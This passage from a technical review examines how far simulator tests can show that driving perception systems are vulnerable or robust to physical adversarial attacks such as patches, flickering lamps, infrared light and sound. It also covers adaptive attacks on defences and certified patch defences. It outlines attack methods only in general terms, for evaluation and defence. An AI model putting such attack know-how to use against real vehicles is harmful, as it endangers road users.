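In most cases, a simulator can include these effects once somebody has described them, and the attack papers provide much of the information needed. Köhler and colleagues could predict the size of the stripes from a camera's technical specifications. Zimmer and colleagues measured how much an infrared lamp changes each colour in the picture at different levels of daylight, and used the measurements to simulate their attack. Kühr and colleagues photographed their real display, overlaid the photographs on a picture of a sign, and tried different positions in software before testing on the road. Ji and colleagues found that their simulated blur closely resembled the blur from the real phone.

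At least one of these effects has since been tested in a driving simulator. Sahu and colleagues included the blur from a disturbed stabiliser in their 2026 CARLA tests, five years after *Poltergeist*. The rolling-shutter and infrared studies added their effects to photographs or recorded video, so the car could not react to them. Whether a driving simulator now includes either effect depends on its version and settings, and a team reporting a null result should say which effects it had switched on.

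A simulator can also include an effect but model it incompletely. Ji and colleagues assume in their model that the stabiliser corrects perfectly for the movement it detects, and they note that real stabilisers can be more complicated. Modelling a rolling shutter requires the exposure time of the car's camera, and modelling infrared light requires knowing whether that camera has an infrared filter.

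Adding one known effect to a simulator can still leave out related ones. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tested low-frequency sound on a webcam with no image stabiliser. They fixed the webcam to a loudspeaker, pointed it at 100 pictures on a monitor, and ran the YOLO11 detector on the video. In two frequency ranges, the detection rate fell by nearly 10 per cent compared with silence. The team suspects that the sound moved the webcam's light, loosely held focusing lens. The effect was small, and the set-up was artificial because the loudspeaker shook the camera directly rather than through the air. Even so, a simulator with Ji and colleagues' stabiliser model added would have treated this webcam as immune to sound, because the webcam has no stabiliser.

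Developers can look for omitted effects themselves by going through the camera part by part and asking what could influence each part from outside. In 2021, Ji and colleagues similarly predicted that later attacks on sensors would use light, infrared, lasers, radio, magnetic fields, heat and fluids. A list like this makes it less likely that an important effect is missing, but it can't show that none is, because the simulator contains no information about effects its designers didn't think of.

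Sometimes it is better to remove an effect from the car than to add it to the simulator. If the camera exposes all its rows at once, a lamp cannot put stripes on a sign by flickering between rows. Like the GPS rule in TCP, this protects against every such flicker pattern without any search. It does not protect against sound or infrared, and Guo and colleagues point out that changing the shutter would add cost for manufacturers.

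### Are these attacks too unlikely to matter?

A different reply is that hardly anyone will attack a car with lasers, loudspeakers or spinning lights. Some of the experiments support this, since one version of the flickering lamp needs access to the victim's car, the spinning display works only in dim light, and the loudspeaker was within arm's reach of the phone. Someone who just wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag. Köhler and colleagues make a similar point about cameras, which an attacker within reach can disable with paint or physical force.

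The expense of an attack is a weaker reason to dismiss it than it seems, because the price can fall quickly. Zimmer and colleagues estimate that infrared projectors cost tens of thousands of dollars and laser equipment costs thousands, while their own method costs less than $50. People also can't see an infrared pattern, so it may stay in place longer than a bag over a sign before anyone notices.

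If the attacks remain rare, the risk is lower, but the system is no more robust. Risk depends on whether an attack works, how often people attempt it and how much harm it does. A claim of robustness covers every attack in the threat model, however unusual. A team can leave expensive attacks out of its threat model, but it needs evidence about prices, access and motives to justify this, and a null result in CARLA does not provide that evidence.

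## How much should each result change one's estimate of vulnerability?

A successful attack in a simulator should make people more confident that the real car is vulnerable, and a null result should make them less confident. Bayes' rule gives the size of each change. It needs a *prior*, the probability that someone gave to the claim before seeing the result, and a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the result would occur if the claim were true with how often it would occur if the claim were false. Let $V$ be the claim that some attack within the threat model works on the real car, and $E$ the result of the simulator test. Then

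$$\frac{P(V \mid E)}{P(\text{not } V \mid E)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)} \times \frac{P(E \mid V)}{P(E \mid \text{not } V)}.$$

The first two fractions are odds, and the last is the likelihood ratio. A probability of 50 per cent corresponds to odds of 1, and 80 per cent to odds of 4. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the result is no evidence either way.

### A model with three unknowns

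The following model is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are assumptions. It describes one search in one simulator, using three quantities:

- $c$ is the chance that a vulnerable car's weakness lies in effects that the simulator models.
- $p$ is the chance that the search finds the weakness if the simulator models it.
- $f$ is the chance that a search which finds no real weakness returns a simulator artefact instead. The model assumes that this chance is the same for vulnerable and robust cars.

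If the car is robust, the search can succeed only by returning an artefact, which happens with probability $f$. If the car is vulnerable, the search finds the real weakness with probability $cp$, and in the remaining cases it may still return an artefact. The likelihood ratio of a success is therefore

$$\frac{cp + (1-cp)f}{f} = 1 - cp + \frac{cp}{f}.$$

A null result requires that the search finds neither a real weakness nor an artefact. Its likelihood ratio is

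$$\frac{(1-cp)(1-f)}{1-f} = 1 - cp.$$

Suppose that $c = 0.5$, $p = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, and that 100 of 200 cars are vulnerable, which gives a prior of 50 per cent. Among the vulnerable cars, the search finds a real weakness in 40 and returns an artefact for 6 of the other 60. It also returns an artefact for 10 of the robust cars. That makes 56 successes, 46 of them on vulnerable cars, so a success raises the estimate to about 82 per cent. The other 144 searches find nothing, and 54 of those cars are vulnerable, so a null result lowers the estimate only to 37.5 per cent.

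The 82 per cent is the chance that the car is vulnerable to something. The chance that the pattern the search found would work on the road is lower, at 40 out of 56, or about 71 per cent.

The table shows how the estimate changes under other assumptions, always starting from 50 per cent.

| Assumption | $c$ | $p$ | $f$ | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
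| Starting example | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 82% | 37.5% |
| Perfect search | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 85% | 33% |
| Simulator models few of the relevant effects | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 63% | 48% |
| Artefacts are common | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 58% | 37.5% |
| Simulator models nearly all of the relevant effects | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 19% |

Even a perfect search that finds nothing leaves the estimate at 33 per cent if the simulator models the weakness only half the time. With $c = 0.1$, a null result barely changes the estimate, because the simulator doesn't model nine out of ten weaknesses.

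The table also shows that a success is not always the stronger evidence. When artefacts are common, a success raises the estimate by 8 points and a null result lowers it by 12.5. In general, a success changes the odds by a larger factor than a null result does only if

$$f < \frac{1-cp}{2-cp}.$$

In the starting example, $f$ must therefore be below 0.375. The limit falls as the simulator and the search improve. If $c$ is 0.95 and the search is perfect, the limit is about 0.05, so a null result would be the stronger evidence if $f$ were 0.1.

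Testers can check a doubtful success, however, by printing the pattern and photographing it. Suppose this check exposes nine out of ten artefacts and every real weakness passes. Then $f$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and a success that passes the check raises the estimate to about 98 per cent. A null result gives testers no pattern to check. More searching can bring $p$ closer to 1, but it cannot change $c$.

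### What values are realistic?

Researchers did not design the following experiments to measure $c$, $p$ or $f$, but the results give a rough idea of how large they might be.

The best evidence on artefacts in attack tests comes from Stocco and colleagues' tests with small electric cars. Of 32 simulated laps in which an attack caused a failure, ten had no matching failure on the real track. If those ten were artefacts, $f$ would be about 0.11, using the values of $c$, $p$ and the prior from the starting example.

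A study of ordinary failures suggests a higher value of $f$. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used three simulators, Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG, to search for roads on which lane-keeping software would leave its lane. On one 70-metre road with three curves, the same software stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two. On average, 47 per cent of the failures found in a single simulator also occurred in the others. If the other 53 per cent were artefacts, $f$ would be about 0.28 on the same assumptions, and a success would raise the estimate from 50 to about 67 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since a failure that occurs in one simulator may be real, and one that occurs in all three may come from a shared error.

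The survey by Shen and colleagues offers a crude starting point for $c$. About half of the published attacks it found alter the surface of an object, which driving simulators can usually represent. So 0.5 could serve as a rough value for a claim about physical attacks in general, although the published attacks may not be typical of the weaknesses that cars have. For a claim about printed patches only, $c$ should be much higher, so a null result should change the estimate more. But $c$ is still below 1, because the simulator may get the patch's colours or reflections wrong.

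The value of $c$ can also be close to zero, even for ordinary driving. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested the driving software Autoware Mini in a situation where a slower car cuts in front of it. The study searched for failures in a simple simulator, which gives the software the exact positions of other vehicles, and separately in CARLA, which simulates LiDAR readings and the physics of the car. Six searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests in total and found no failure that CARLA confirmed. The searches in CARLA averaged 320 tests and 129 failures each. A team with only the simple simulator would have gained almost no evidence of safety from its thousands of tests.

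The same study, which ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator with two driving programs, includes a case that the model cannot represent. For one program, the published rates imply that a failure in the simple simulator made a failure in the detailed one less likely, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. For the other, the ratio was about 1.4, which is weak evidence. The model's ratio for a successful attack can never fall below 1, because the model assumes that artefacts are equally common for vulnerable and robust systems. In this experiment, the simple simulator seems to have produced false failures mostly in scenarios that the detailed one showed to be safe. Some scenarios came from a search for failures, so a different sample might give different ratios.

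These comparisons use a more detailed simulator as the reference, but *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a real car. The researchers built a virtual copy of a test site in the LGSVL simulator and had Baidu's Apollo software turn right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe, meaning the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The team then repeated seven of the tests at the real site with a pedestrian dummy, in 23 runs.

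Two of the seven tests had been unsafe in the simulator. The real car was unsafe in five of the eight runs of those tests, including one in which it hit the dummy. The other five tests had been safe in the simulator, and the real car was safe in 14 of the 15 runs of those tests. In this experiment, simulated passes predicted the real car's behaviour more accurately than simulated failures did.

With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 24 to 91 per cent for the unsafe tests and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the safe ones. Chance also affected individual tests. One of the unsafe tests produced two safe runs and two unsafe ones, and the exception among the safe tests came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with a minimum of 5.85 metres in simulation. The team started the dummy by hand, which probably added to this variation.

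Each simulated pass supported only the claim that the car is safe when a pedestrian moves in one particular way. The tests could check that claim directly, but not a claim of robustness to attack, which covers every pattern of movement in the threat model. Nobody in the tests was also adjusting the pedestrian's movements to exploit the difference between the simulator and the site.

### Why more runs in the same simulator add so little

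A team that gets a null result may repeat the search, starting from different patterns. If each repetition were independent evidence, ten null results would multiply the odds by $(1-cp)^{10}$, and the estimate in the starting example would fall from 50 per cent to 0.6 per cent. But the repetitions are not independent, because they all use the same simulator. If it does not model the weakness, every search will miss it. For $n$ searches, the correct likelihood ratio is

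$$(1 - c) + c(1-p)^n.$$

The second term shrinks quickly as the team adds searches, while the first stays the same.

| Number of null results | Estimate if each counts as independent | Estimate if all share the same simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 26% | 34% |
| 3 | 18% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 33.3% |

Even this favours the team, since it assumes each search has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding a weakness that the simulator models. If all ten searches use the same optimiser and it has a fault, they may all fail for the same reason.

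Repeated successes have a similar problem, so the 360 simulated crashes in the Dirty Road tests were not 360 independent pieces of evidence. Repeated runs still help measure chance variation. In the test with the hesitating pedestrian, the team ran the same simulation five times and got slightly different paths each time, although the simulator was deterministic.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe the same limit for ordinary safety tests. Let $\theta^s$ be the true failure rate in the simulator, $\theta^r$ the true rate on the road, and $\hat\theta^s$ and $\hat\theta^r$ the rates that testers measure. The difference between the two measurements has three parts:

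$$\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r = (\hat\theta^s - \theta^s) + (\theta^s - \theta^r) + (\theta^r - \hat\theta^r).$$

More simulated runs reduce the first part, and more road tests reduce the last. The middle part, the simulator's own error, stays the same until someone improves the simulator.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25 per cent. The testers want to be 95 per cent confident that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but their confidence is only 83 per cent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91 per cent, and they reach 95 per cent only after improving the simulator. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.69 to 2.98.

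This interval is very narrow, but it describes the rate in the simulator. The testers had accepted a simulator that might be wrong by up to two percentage points, and the rate of 3.4 per cent measured on the road lies outside the interval. A reader who applied the interval to real driving would be far too confident.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that a small road sample can make a bad simulator look accurate. If failures are rare, a few hundred road scenarios will probably include none, so a simulator that wrongly shows no failures will seem to match. Attacks are an extreme case, because ordinary road data contain hardly any. The researchers suggest treating false alarms, which may be tolerable, differently from missed hazards, which could be catastrophic. They leave a Bayesian version of their method, which would include prior knowledge about the simulator's accuracy, for future work.

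Testing in a different simulator can provide more evidence than another search in the same one, because it may include effects that the first omits. Suppose a second simulator also has $c = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$. If the effects it models are independent of those in the first, null results in both lower the estimate from 50 to about 26 per cent. If it omits exactly the same effects, the estimate falls only to 34 per cent, as it would after a second search in the original simulator. Real pairs of simulators probably lie in between. Different simulators can disagree about the same system, but many share basic simplifications, such as describing light with only red, green and blue.

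Using two simulators together also helps to remove artefacts. In the 2025 study of lane-keeping software, the share of failures that held up across simulators rose from 47 to 70 per cent when the search evaluated every road in two simulators at once. This search looks for failures on which the simulators agree, so it is better at confirming successful attacks than at supporting a null result. A weakness that appears in only one simulator may be real, but the search would explore it less.

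### What 300 failed trials show

Statisticians have a standard way to interpret a series of trials with no successes. If each trial succeeds with probability $q$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no success in $n$ trials is $(1-q)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with this outcome at the 95 per cent confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

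The approximation is good when $n$ is more than about 30. The earlier limits of 26 per cent for ten runs and 63 per cent for three come from the exact formula.

If none of 300 trials succeeds, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is about 1 per cent. This result does not show that the rate is zero, because an attack with a 0.5 per cent success rate would still fail in all 300 trials about 22 per cent of the time.

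Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of medical studies, warns that finding no cases does not prove that a drug is harmless. It advises asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. The formula accounts for the number of patients but not the thoroughness of the search. If the researchers never ran the blood test that would show liver damage, even a trial with ten thousand patients would report no cases. Likewise, running more simulated tests cannot reveal a failure caused by an effect that the simulator omits.

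The bound is even less useful for judging the risk from an attacker, because it limits the share of patterns that work, and an attacker needs only one. If 0.5 per cent of patterns work on the real car, someone who tried 1,000 patterns at random would have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. Real attackers don't pick at random, so they may succeed even if the share is far smaller.

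The formula also assumes that all the trials come from the same random process. If a team runs 300 gradient searches from random starting patterns and none succeeds, the bound implies that another search of the same type in the same simulator would probably fail too. It does not apply to other types of search or to what would happen outside the simulator.

### When researchers already expect the attack to work

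A prior of 50 per cent is too low for many of the systems tested. Researchers have successfully attacked many kinds of image-recognition model, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that an attacker can often reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, even when the model normally outperforms people. A prior of 95 per cent that some physical attack works seems reasonable for a detector with no special defence.

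If the estimate starts at 95 per cent and the other numbers are as in the first example, a success raises it to about 99 per cent and a null result lowers it to about 92 per cent. Neither result would change what a manufacturer should do. A null result is also a reason to suspect the search. Suppose the team thinks its search is equally likely to work as intended ($p = 0.8$) or to have a fault that makes it useless ($p = 0$). After a null result, the chance of a fault rises from 50 to about 62 per cent.

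Asking under which conditions an attack works is more useful, because the answer is often uncertain and affects what engineers should fix. Yuan and Zhang found that the range of views from which a patch worked in street scenes varied with direction and with the model under attack. A patch could work on a car coming from one side and fail on a car coming from the other, and a result for one model did not carry over to another. They also found that varying the viewing geometry during the search made patches work from more viewpoints, while penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes between pixels mainly affected how easily the patch could be printed and how smooth it looked.

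The attacker's goal also matters, as Wong and colleagues showed with their stopping and steering patches. They propose a public ranking in which some researchers submit attacks and others submit more robust driving programs, all tested in the same simulated environments. This would show which attacks work against which programs, whereas a single published success shows only that one attack worked against one program.

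One can apply the model to each condition with its own prior. Wang and colleagues' redesigned pattern made the simulated car cross the stop line in all ten runs at 35 mph and in none at 25 mph. The success should greatly increase the estimate of vulnerability at 35 mph. The null result should reduce the estimate at 25 mph only a little, because a better search might still find a pattern that works. A modified search did find one, although it worked in only one of ten runs.

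## What can a defence claim on the strength of simulator tests?

A defence against physical attacks changes a perception system so that attacks that used to work now fail. Most of the evidence for a defence therefore consists of failed attacks, and errors in the simulator can make the defence look better or worse than it is.

Suppose that a set of patches hides a stop sign on 60 of 100 real approaches without a defence and on 40 with it. The defence stops a third of the attacks that would have succeeded. If the simulator weakens patches, perhaps by bleaching their colours, it might show 30 successes without the defence and 5 with it, and the developers would report that the defence stops five in six. A simulator that strengthens attacks might show 90 without the defence and 80 with it, which understates the defence at one in nine. *ALLUDE* concludes that pasting patches onto finished images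 has this second effect.

Pasting patches into the image could make some defences look more effective than they are. Several defences look for the patch and blank it out. A pasted patch has no shadow and does not darken with the scene, so it may be easier to find than a printed one, and a defence trained on pasted patches could learn to detect the pasting. Developers can't correct for the error if they don't know whether pasting makes their defence look stronger or weaker.

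### A defence tested in CARLA

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents REIN-EAD, a defence that moves the camera to get more views of a scene instead of relying on one image. One model keeps a running estimate of what is in the scene. Another is trained by trial and error to choose camera movements that reduce the uncertainty. The approach is plausible, since Yuan and Zhang found that many patches work only from a narrow range of views.

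For the driving test, the team put patches on the sides of all 41 vehicle models in CARLA's library. Each patch covered 25 per cent of the box that frames the vehicle in the first view. They made the patches with four methods, all meant to hide the vehicle from a YOLOv5 detector. EoT, SIB and UAP produce patterns that look like noise, while AdvCaT's patterns look more like ordinary camouflage. The table gives the detector's average precision in per cent and includes, for comparison, PatchZero, an older defence that finds a patch and blanks it out.

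| Defence | No attack | EoT | SIB | UAP | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 38.9 |
| PatchZero, trained on attacked images | 80.9 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 40.5 |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

REIN-EAD did very well in the simulator, losing at most 1.2 points under attack. It also outperformed the other defences against patches of six different shapes.

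PatchZero's results are a reason to read REIN-EAD's with caution. PatchZero kept most of the detector's accuracy against the three noisy patterns, but it was barely better than no defence against AdvCaT, which uses camouflage. Tests with only the first three methods would have missed this weakness. Four methods are still a small sample, and a fifth might defeat REIN-EAD.

Yang and colleagues describe REIN-EAD as robust to unseen and adaptive attacks and "suitable for real-world complex tasks", including autonomous driving. The CARLA table supports a narrower claim about four kinds of patch, one detector and one renderer. It also reports average precision, which measures detection, not driving. A car in a lane has little freedom to choose its viewpoint, and the table does not show whether the camera movements the defence requires would be possible in traffic.

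### Attacks that take the defence into account

The most important part of a defence's threat model is usually whether the attacker knows about the defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed with that knowledge.

If $f$ is the detector and $D$ the step that cleans the image, an ordinary attacker searches for a pattern $p$ that minimises $L(f(t(x,p)))$, as described earlier. An adaptive attacker puts the defence inside the search:

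$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(f(D(t(x,p))))\big]$$

This favours patterns that are smooth enough to survive $D$ and still fool $f$ when the defence blanks out noisy areas. If $D$ contains a step without a usable gradient, such as the decision to blank a region, the attacker has to replace that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, much as researchers do with rounding.

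Many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks, as Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) note in their survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 of them, although the developers had attempted adaptive tests themselves. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 patch defences with 13 attacks and 11 detectors, and found that adaptive attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses". Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well. This may be because they are harder to fool, or only because it is harder to find a patch that fools them, which would not protect a car from a more patient attacker. The study also found that a defence's accuracy at locating patches was a poor guide to its performance, and that the detector's average precision on the attacked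 object was a much better one.

In its developers' tests on classifying 3D objects, REIN-EAD faced an adaptive attack, which targeted the recognition model and the defence together. The other defences became much less effective under this attack, and REIN-EAD remained the strongest. The main CARLA comparison lists no adaptive attack. One would be hard to build there because the attacker would have to work out how each change in the pattern alters the camera's later movements, and CARLA provides no gradients for that. A failed adaptive attack in CARLA might therefore reflect the simulator's limits more than the defence's strength.

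Comparing attacks of different strength can reveal when a system looks robust only because the attack was weak. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked driving planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from driving logs. One planner lost at most 3.3 per cent of its performance to patches, but digital attacks, which have fewer constraints, degraded it badly. The paper therefore attributes the small loss to the difficulty of optimising a single patch for all scenes, not to general robustness.

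### Could the test have found a weakness?

A *positive control* is a known weakness that testers include to check that their test can detect it. Medical laboratories do the same when they run a sample known to be infected alongside patients' samples. If the test doesn't detect the known infection, the laboratory can't rely on the patients' negative results.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built a control for attack searches. They altered a model slightly so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example, which a sound search must then find. For 11 of 13 published defences, the search that the defence's developers had used failed this test. The stronger attacks that had since broken those defences passed it.

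The control checks the search but not the simulator. To check the simulator, a team should take an attack that already works on a real camera and run it in simulation against the undefended system. Shen and colleagues did this in effect when they rebuilt ShapeShifter and RP2 and got success rates close to the published physical ones. If the attack fails in the simulator, the simulator is weakening it, and later failures of attacks on the defended system are weak evidence that the defence works.

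Reproducing a known attack can also reveal effects that a simulator omits. A team that tried the infrared attack on traffic signs in an ordinary simulator would see it fail, and would learn that the simulator cannot test defences against it. A successful control with a printed patch would not reveal this omission.

The model from the previous section shows roughly how much controls matter. In its starting example, a null result lowers the estimate of vulnerability from 50 to 37.5 per cent. If there is an even chance that a fault makes the search useless, the estimate falls only to 44 per cent. A control that rules out the fault lowers it to 37.5 per cent. If controls with real attacks also justify raising the chance that the simulator models the weakness from 50 to 80 per cent, the same null result lowers the estimate to about 26 per cent.

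Testing a defence in another simulator adds evidence because the defence, unlike an ordinary detector, may have learned from one renderer's images, including the renderer's quirks. The most informative test is therefore to train the defence in one simulator and attack it in another.

Finally, the team can print the simulated patterns that came closest to beating the defence and film them with the car's own camera. Measuring the detector's confidence is more useful than counting successful attacks, because it shows how far the simulator was wrong even when every attack fails. The team should also print some patterns that were not near-misses in simulation, because a pattern that left the detector confident there may still fool it on real footage.

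### Defences that come with a proof

A *certified defence* comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated set can change the output, so it doesn't depend on a search for attacks. The best-known example for patches is PatchCleanser, which works with any image classifier. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*.

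PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks. The masks are placed so that at least one completely hides a patch of the permitted size, wherever it is. For a patch 20 pixels wide in an image 128 pixels wide, Saxena and colleagues used 36 overlapping masks, each 38 pixels wide. The defence classifies the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and classifies the image again with each of the other masks added in turn. It returns the minority label if that label stays the same every time, and otherwise returns the majority label.

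To certify an image, the developers take the clean version and check that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, counting each mask alone as a pair with itself. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations. If all 666 are right, no permitted patch can change the answer:

1. Some mask hides the patch. Under that mask, the patched image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the label is right.
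2. If all the labels agree, they agree with this one and are right.
3. A mask that gives a wrong label cannot survive the second round, because adding the mask that hides the patch turns the label back into the right one.
4. If the right label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch gives it under every addition, so the defence returns it. If the right label is in the majority, the defence returns it by default.

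The proof makes no assumption about the colours inside the patch or how the attacker found them. It concerns the image that reaches the classifier, so it doesn't depend on a renderer. It would cover infrared light confined to a small square of the sign, whether or not any simulator models it.

With a normally trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8 per cent of 2,000 traffic sign test images. The masks were large enough to hide the digits of a speed limit, and 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same without them. Saxena and colleagues retrained the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, often near the centre, and the certified share rose to 60.0 per cent. With the defence, accuracy on clean images was 93.7 per cent, compared with 99.2 per cent for the normal classifier without it.

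They also attacked the defended classifier with actual patches, and it labelled 85.7 per cent of the images correctly. The share of test images that are safe from every permitted patch is therefore between 60.0 per cent, the certified figure, and 85.7 per cent. Their patches targeted the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack would probably lower the upper figure. For the normally trained classifier, the range is 4.8 to 74.6 per cent, which shows that an attack test alone establishes little about safety from every permitted patch.

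Certified accuracy is higher on some other tasks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with one square patch covering 2 per cent of the pixels. PatchCleanser with a vision transformer, a more recent kind of classifier, certified 62.1 per cent of images, and the paper's own method certified 75.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the two methods certified 89.1 and 96.4 per cent with a 2.4 per cent patch.

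The higher figures need some caution. CertMask classifies each masked image only once, which is much faster. Wherever a patch is, six of the masks hide it, and if the labels disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly six times. But a patch would also satisfy this rule if it made exactly six of the other masked images agree on one wrong label. The paper's four theorems are about whether the masks cover the patch, so they don't rule this out. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to deal with this problem.

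### What the proof leaves out

Every certificate holds only for a stated set of image changes. For the traffic signs, the set is limited to changes within one square patch covering up to 2.4 per cent of the pixels. In an image showing an area 90 centimetres wide, that patch would be a sticker about 14 centimetres across. The certificate gives no protection against many of the physical attacks described earlier, including Eykholt and colleagues' pair of stickers, the stripes from a flickering lamp and the blur from a disturbed image stabiliser. It would therefore be a mistake to describe the system as "provably robust to physical attacks".

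Developers can certify a defence against larger patches, but the guarantee then covers a smaller share of images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a significant drop in that share for one masking defence as the patch grew. In Lyu and colleagues' tests on images 224 pixels wide, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to nearly zero as the patch grew from 30 to 130 pixels across.

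PatchCleanser here only classifies a cropped picture of a sign, so its certificate also doesn't cover an attack that hides the sign from the detector. Speed matters too, since the defence runs the classifier between 36 and 666 times for each image.

Certification also requires the clean image and its correct label, which a car on the road does not have. A certified accuracy of 60 per cent on a test set therefore does not establish whether the defence is guaranteed to work on the sign in front of the car. *MRCert* (2026) tries to address this by certifying images that may already contain a patch.

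Simulators and physical tests are still useful here. A camera's sharpening and resizing can spread a sticker's effect into neighbouring pixels, so the changed area may be larger than the sticker. Photographs of printed patches can show whether the change stays inside the permitted square, which is much easier to test than whether any pattern fools the model.

### When does a simulated margin carry over to the road?

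Without a certificate, a developer may still argue that the defended detector's confidence scores in the simulator are high enough that small differences from reality cannot matter. This argument is valid under a precise condition.

Let $s_{\text{sim}}(a)$ be the detector's confidence in the stop sign under attack $a$ in the simulator, and $s_{\text{real}}(a)$ its confidence under the same attack on the road. The detector reports the sign if its confidence is above a threshold $\tau$. The *margin* is the distance above the threshold. Suppose that the simulated and real scores never differ by more than $\delta$ for any attack in the threat model $A$:

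$$|s_{\text{real}}(a) - s_{\text{sim}}(a)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } a \in A.$$

Suppose also that the smallest simulated margin is larger than $\delta$:

$$\min_{a \in A} s_{\text{sim}}(a) - \tau > \delta.$$

Then for every attack

$$s_{\text{real}}(a) \ge s_{\text{sim}}(a) - \delta > \tau,$$

so the real detector reports the sign whatever the attacker does within the threat model.

In a numerical example, the threshold is 0.5 and the lowest score the team found in the simulator is 0.62, so the margin is 0.12. The team prints some of the patterns and finds that real and simulated scores differ by 0.05 on average, but by 0.3 for one pattern. The margin is larger than the average gap but smaller than the largest one, so it doesn't guarantee detection. A pattern that scores 0.62 in the simulator could score as low as 0.32 in reality, and the detector would miss the sign.

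A system that fails this condition may still be safe, because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, the pattern with the gap of 0.3 might have scored 0.95 in the simulator and 0.65 on the road, while the pattern that scored 0.62 in the simulator might have dropped only to 0.57 on the road.

The harder problem is that the team doesn't know either worst case. It has tried only a subset $T$ of the attacks, and with $g(a)$ for the gap between the two scores,

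$$\min_{a \in T} s_{\text{sim}}(a) \ge \min_{a \in A} s_{\text{sim}}(a), \qquad \max_{a \in T} g(a) \le \max_{a \in A} g(a).$$

The lowest score found is at or above the true minimum, and the largest gap found is at or below the true maximum. Any error therefore makes the defence look safer than it is. Larger random samples reduce these errors slowly, because patterns that combine a low score with a large gap are rare, whereas an attacker would look for them deliberately.

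A proven bound on the gap would solve this. If the real and rendered images never differed by more than $\varepsilon$, and a change of that size could never move the detector's score by more than $K\varepsilon$, then $\delta = K\varepsilon$ would bound the gap for every pattern. But $K$ can be very large for a neural network, and an effect the simulator omits, such as a flickering lamp, can change the image by far more than any $\varepsilon$ measured in ordinary driving.

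### Does the model rely on the same evidence in both settings?

Comparing scores can also hide a problem, since a model may give the same output in the simulator and on the road for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, propose a way to detect this. They start from a real picture and search for a small change that shifts the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change form a *decisive map*, a rough picture of what the output depends on. They do the same for the synthetic twin of the scene and average both maps onto a grid of 16 by 16 cells. Their metric, Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF), is the mean squared difference between the two grids:

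$$\text{DFF} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\big(\tilde M(x_{\text{real}})_i - \tilde M(x_{\text{syn}})_i\big)^2$$

A low value means that the model relied on similar parts of both pictures.

The study used 96 matched pairs of real and synthetic driving scenes. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of every scene, and three models processed the results: one that steers, one that marks the drivable road and one that marks lane lines. DFF had little to do with how well a model's outputs on the real and synthetic scenes agreed (the rank correlations were 0.22, −0.14 and −0.09). On average, poles, traffic lights and vegetation influenced the models less in the synthetic pictures than in the real ones. If driving simulators have the same bias, an attack on roadside objects might look weaker in them than it is.

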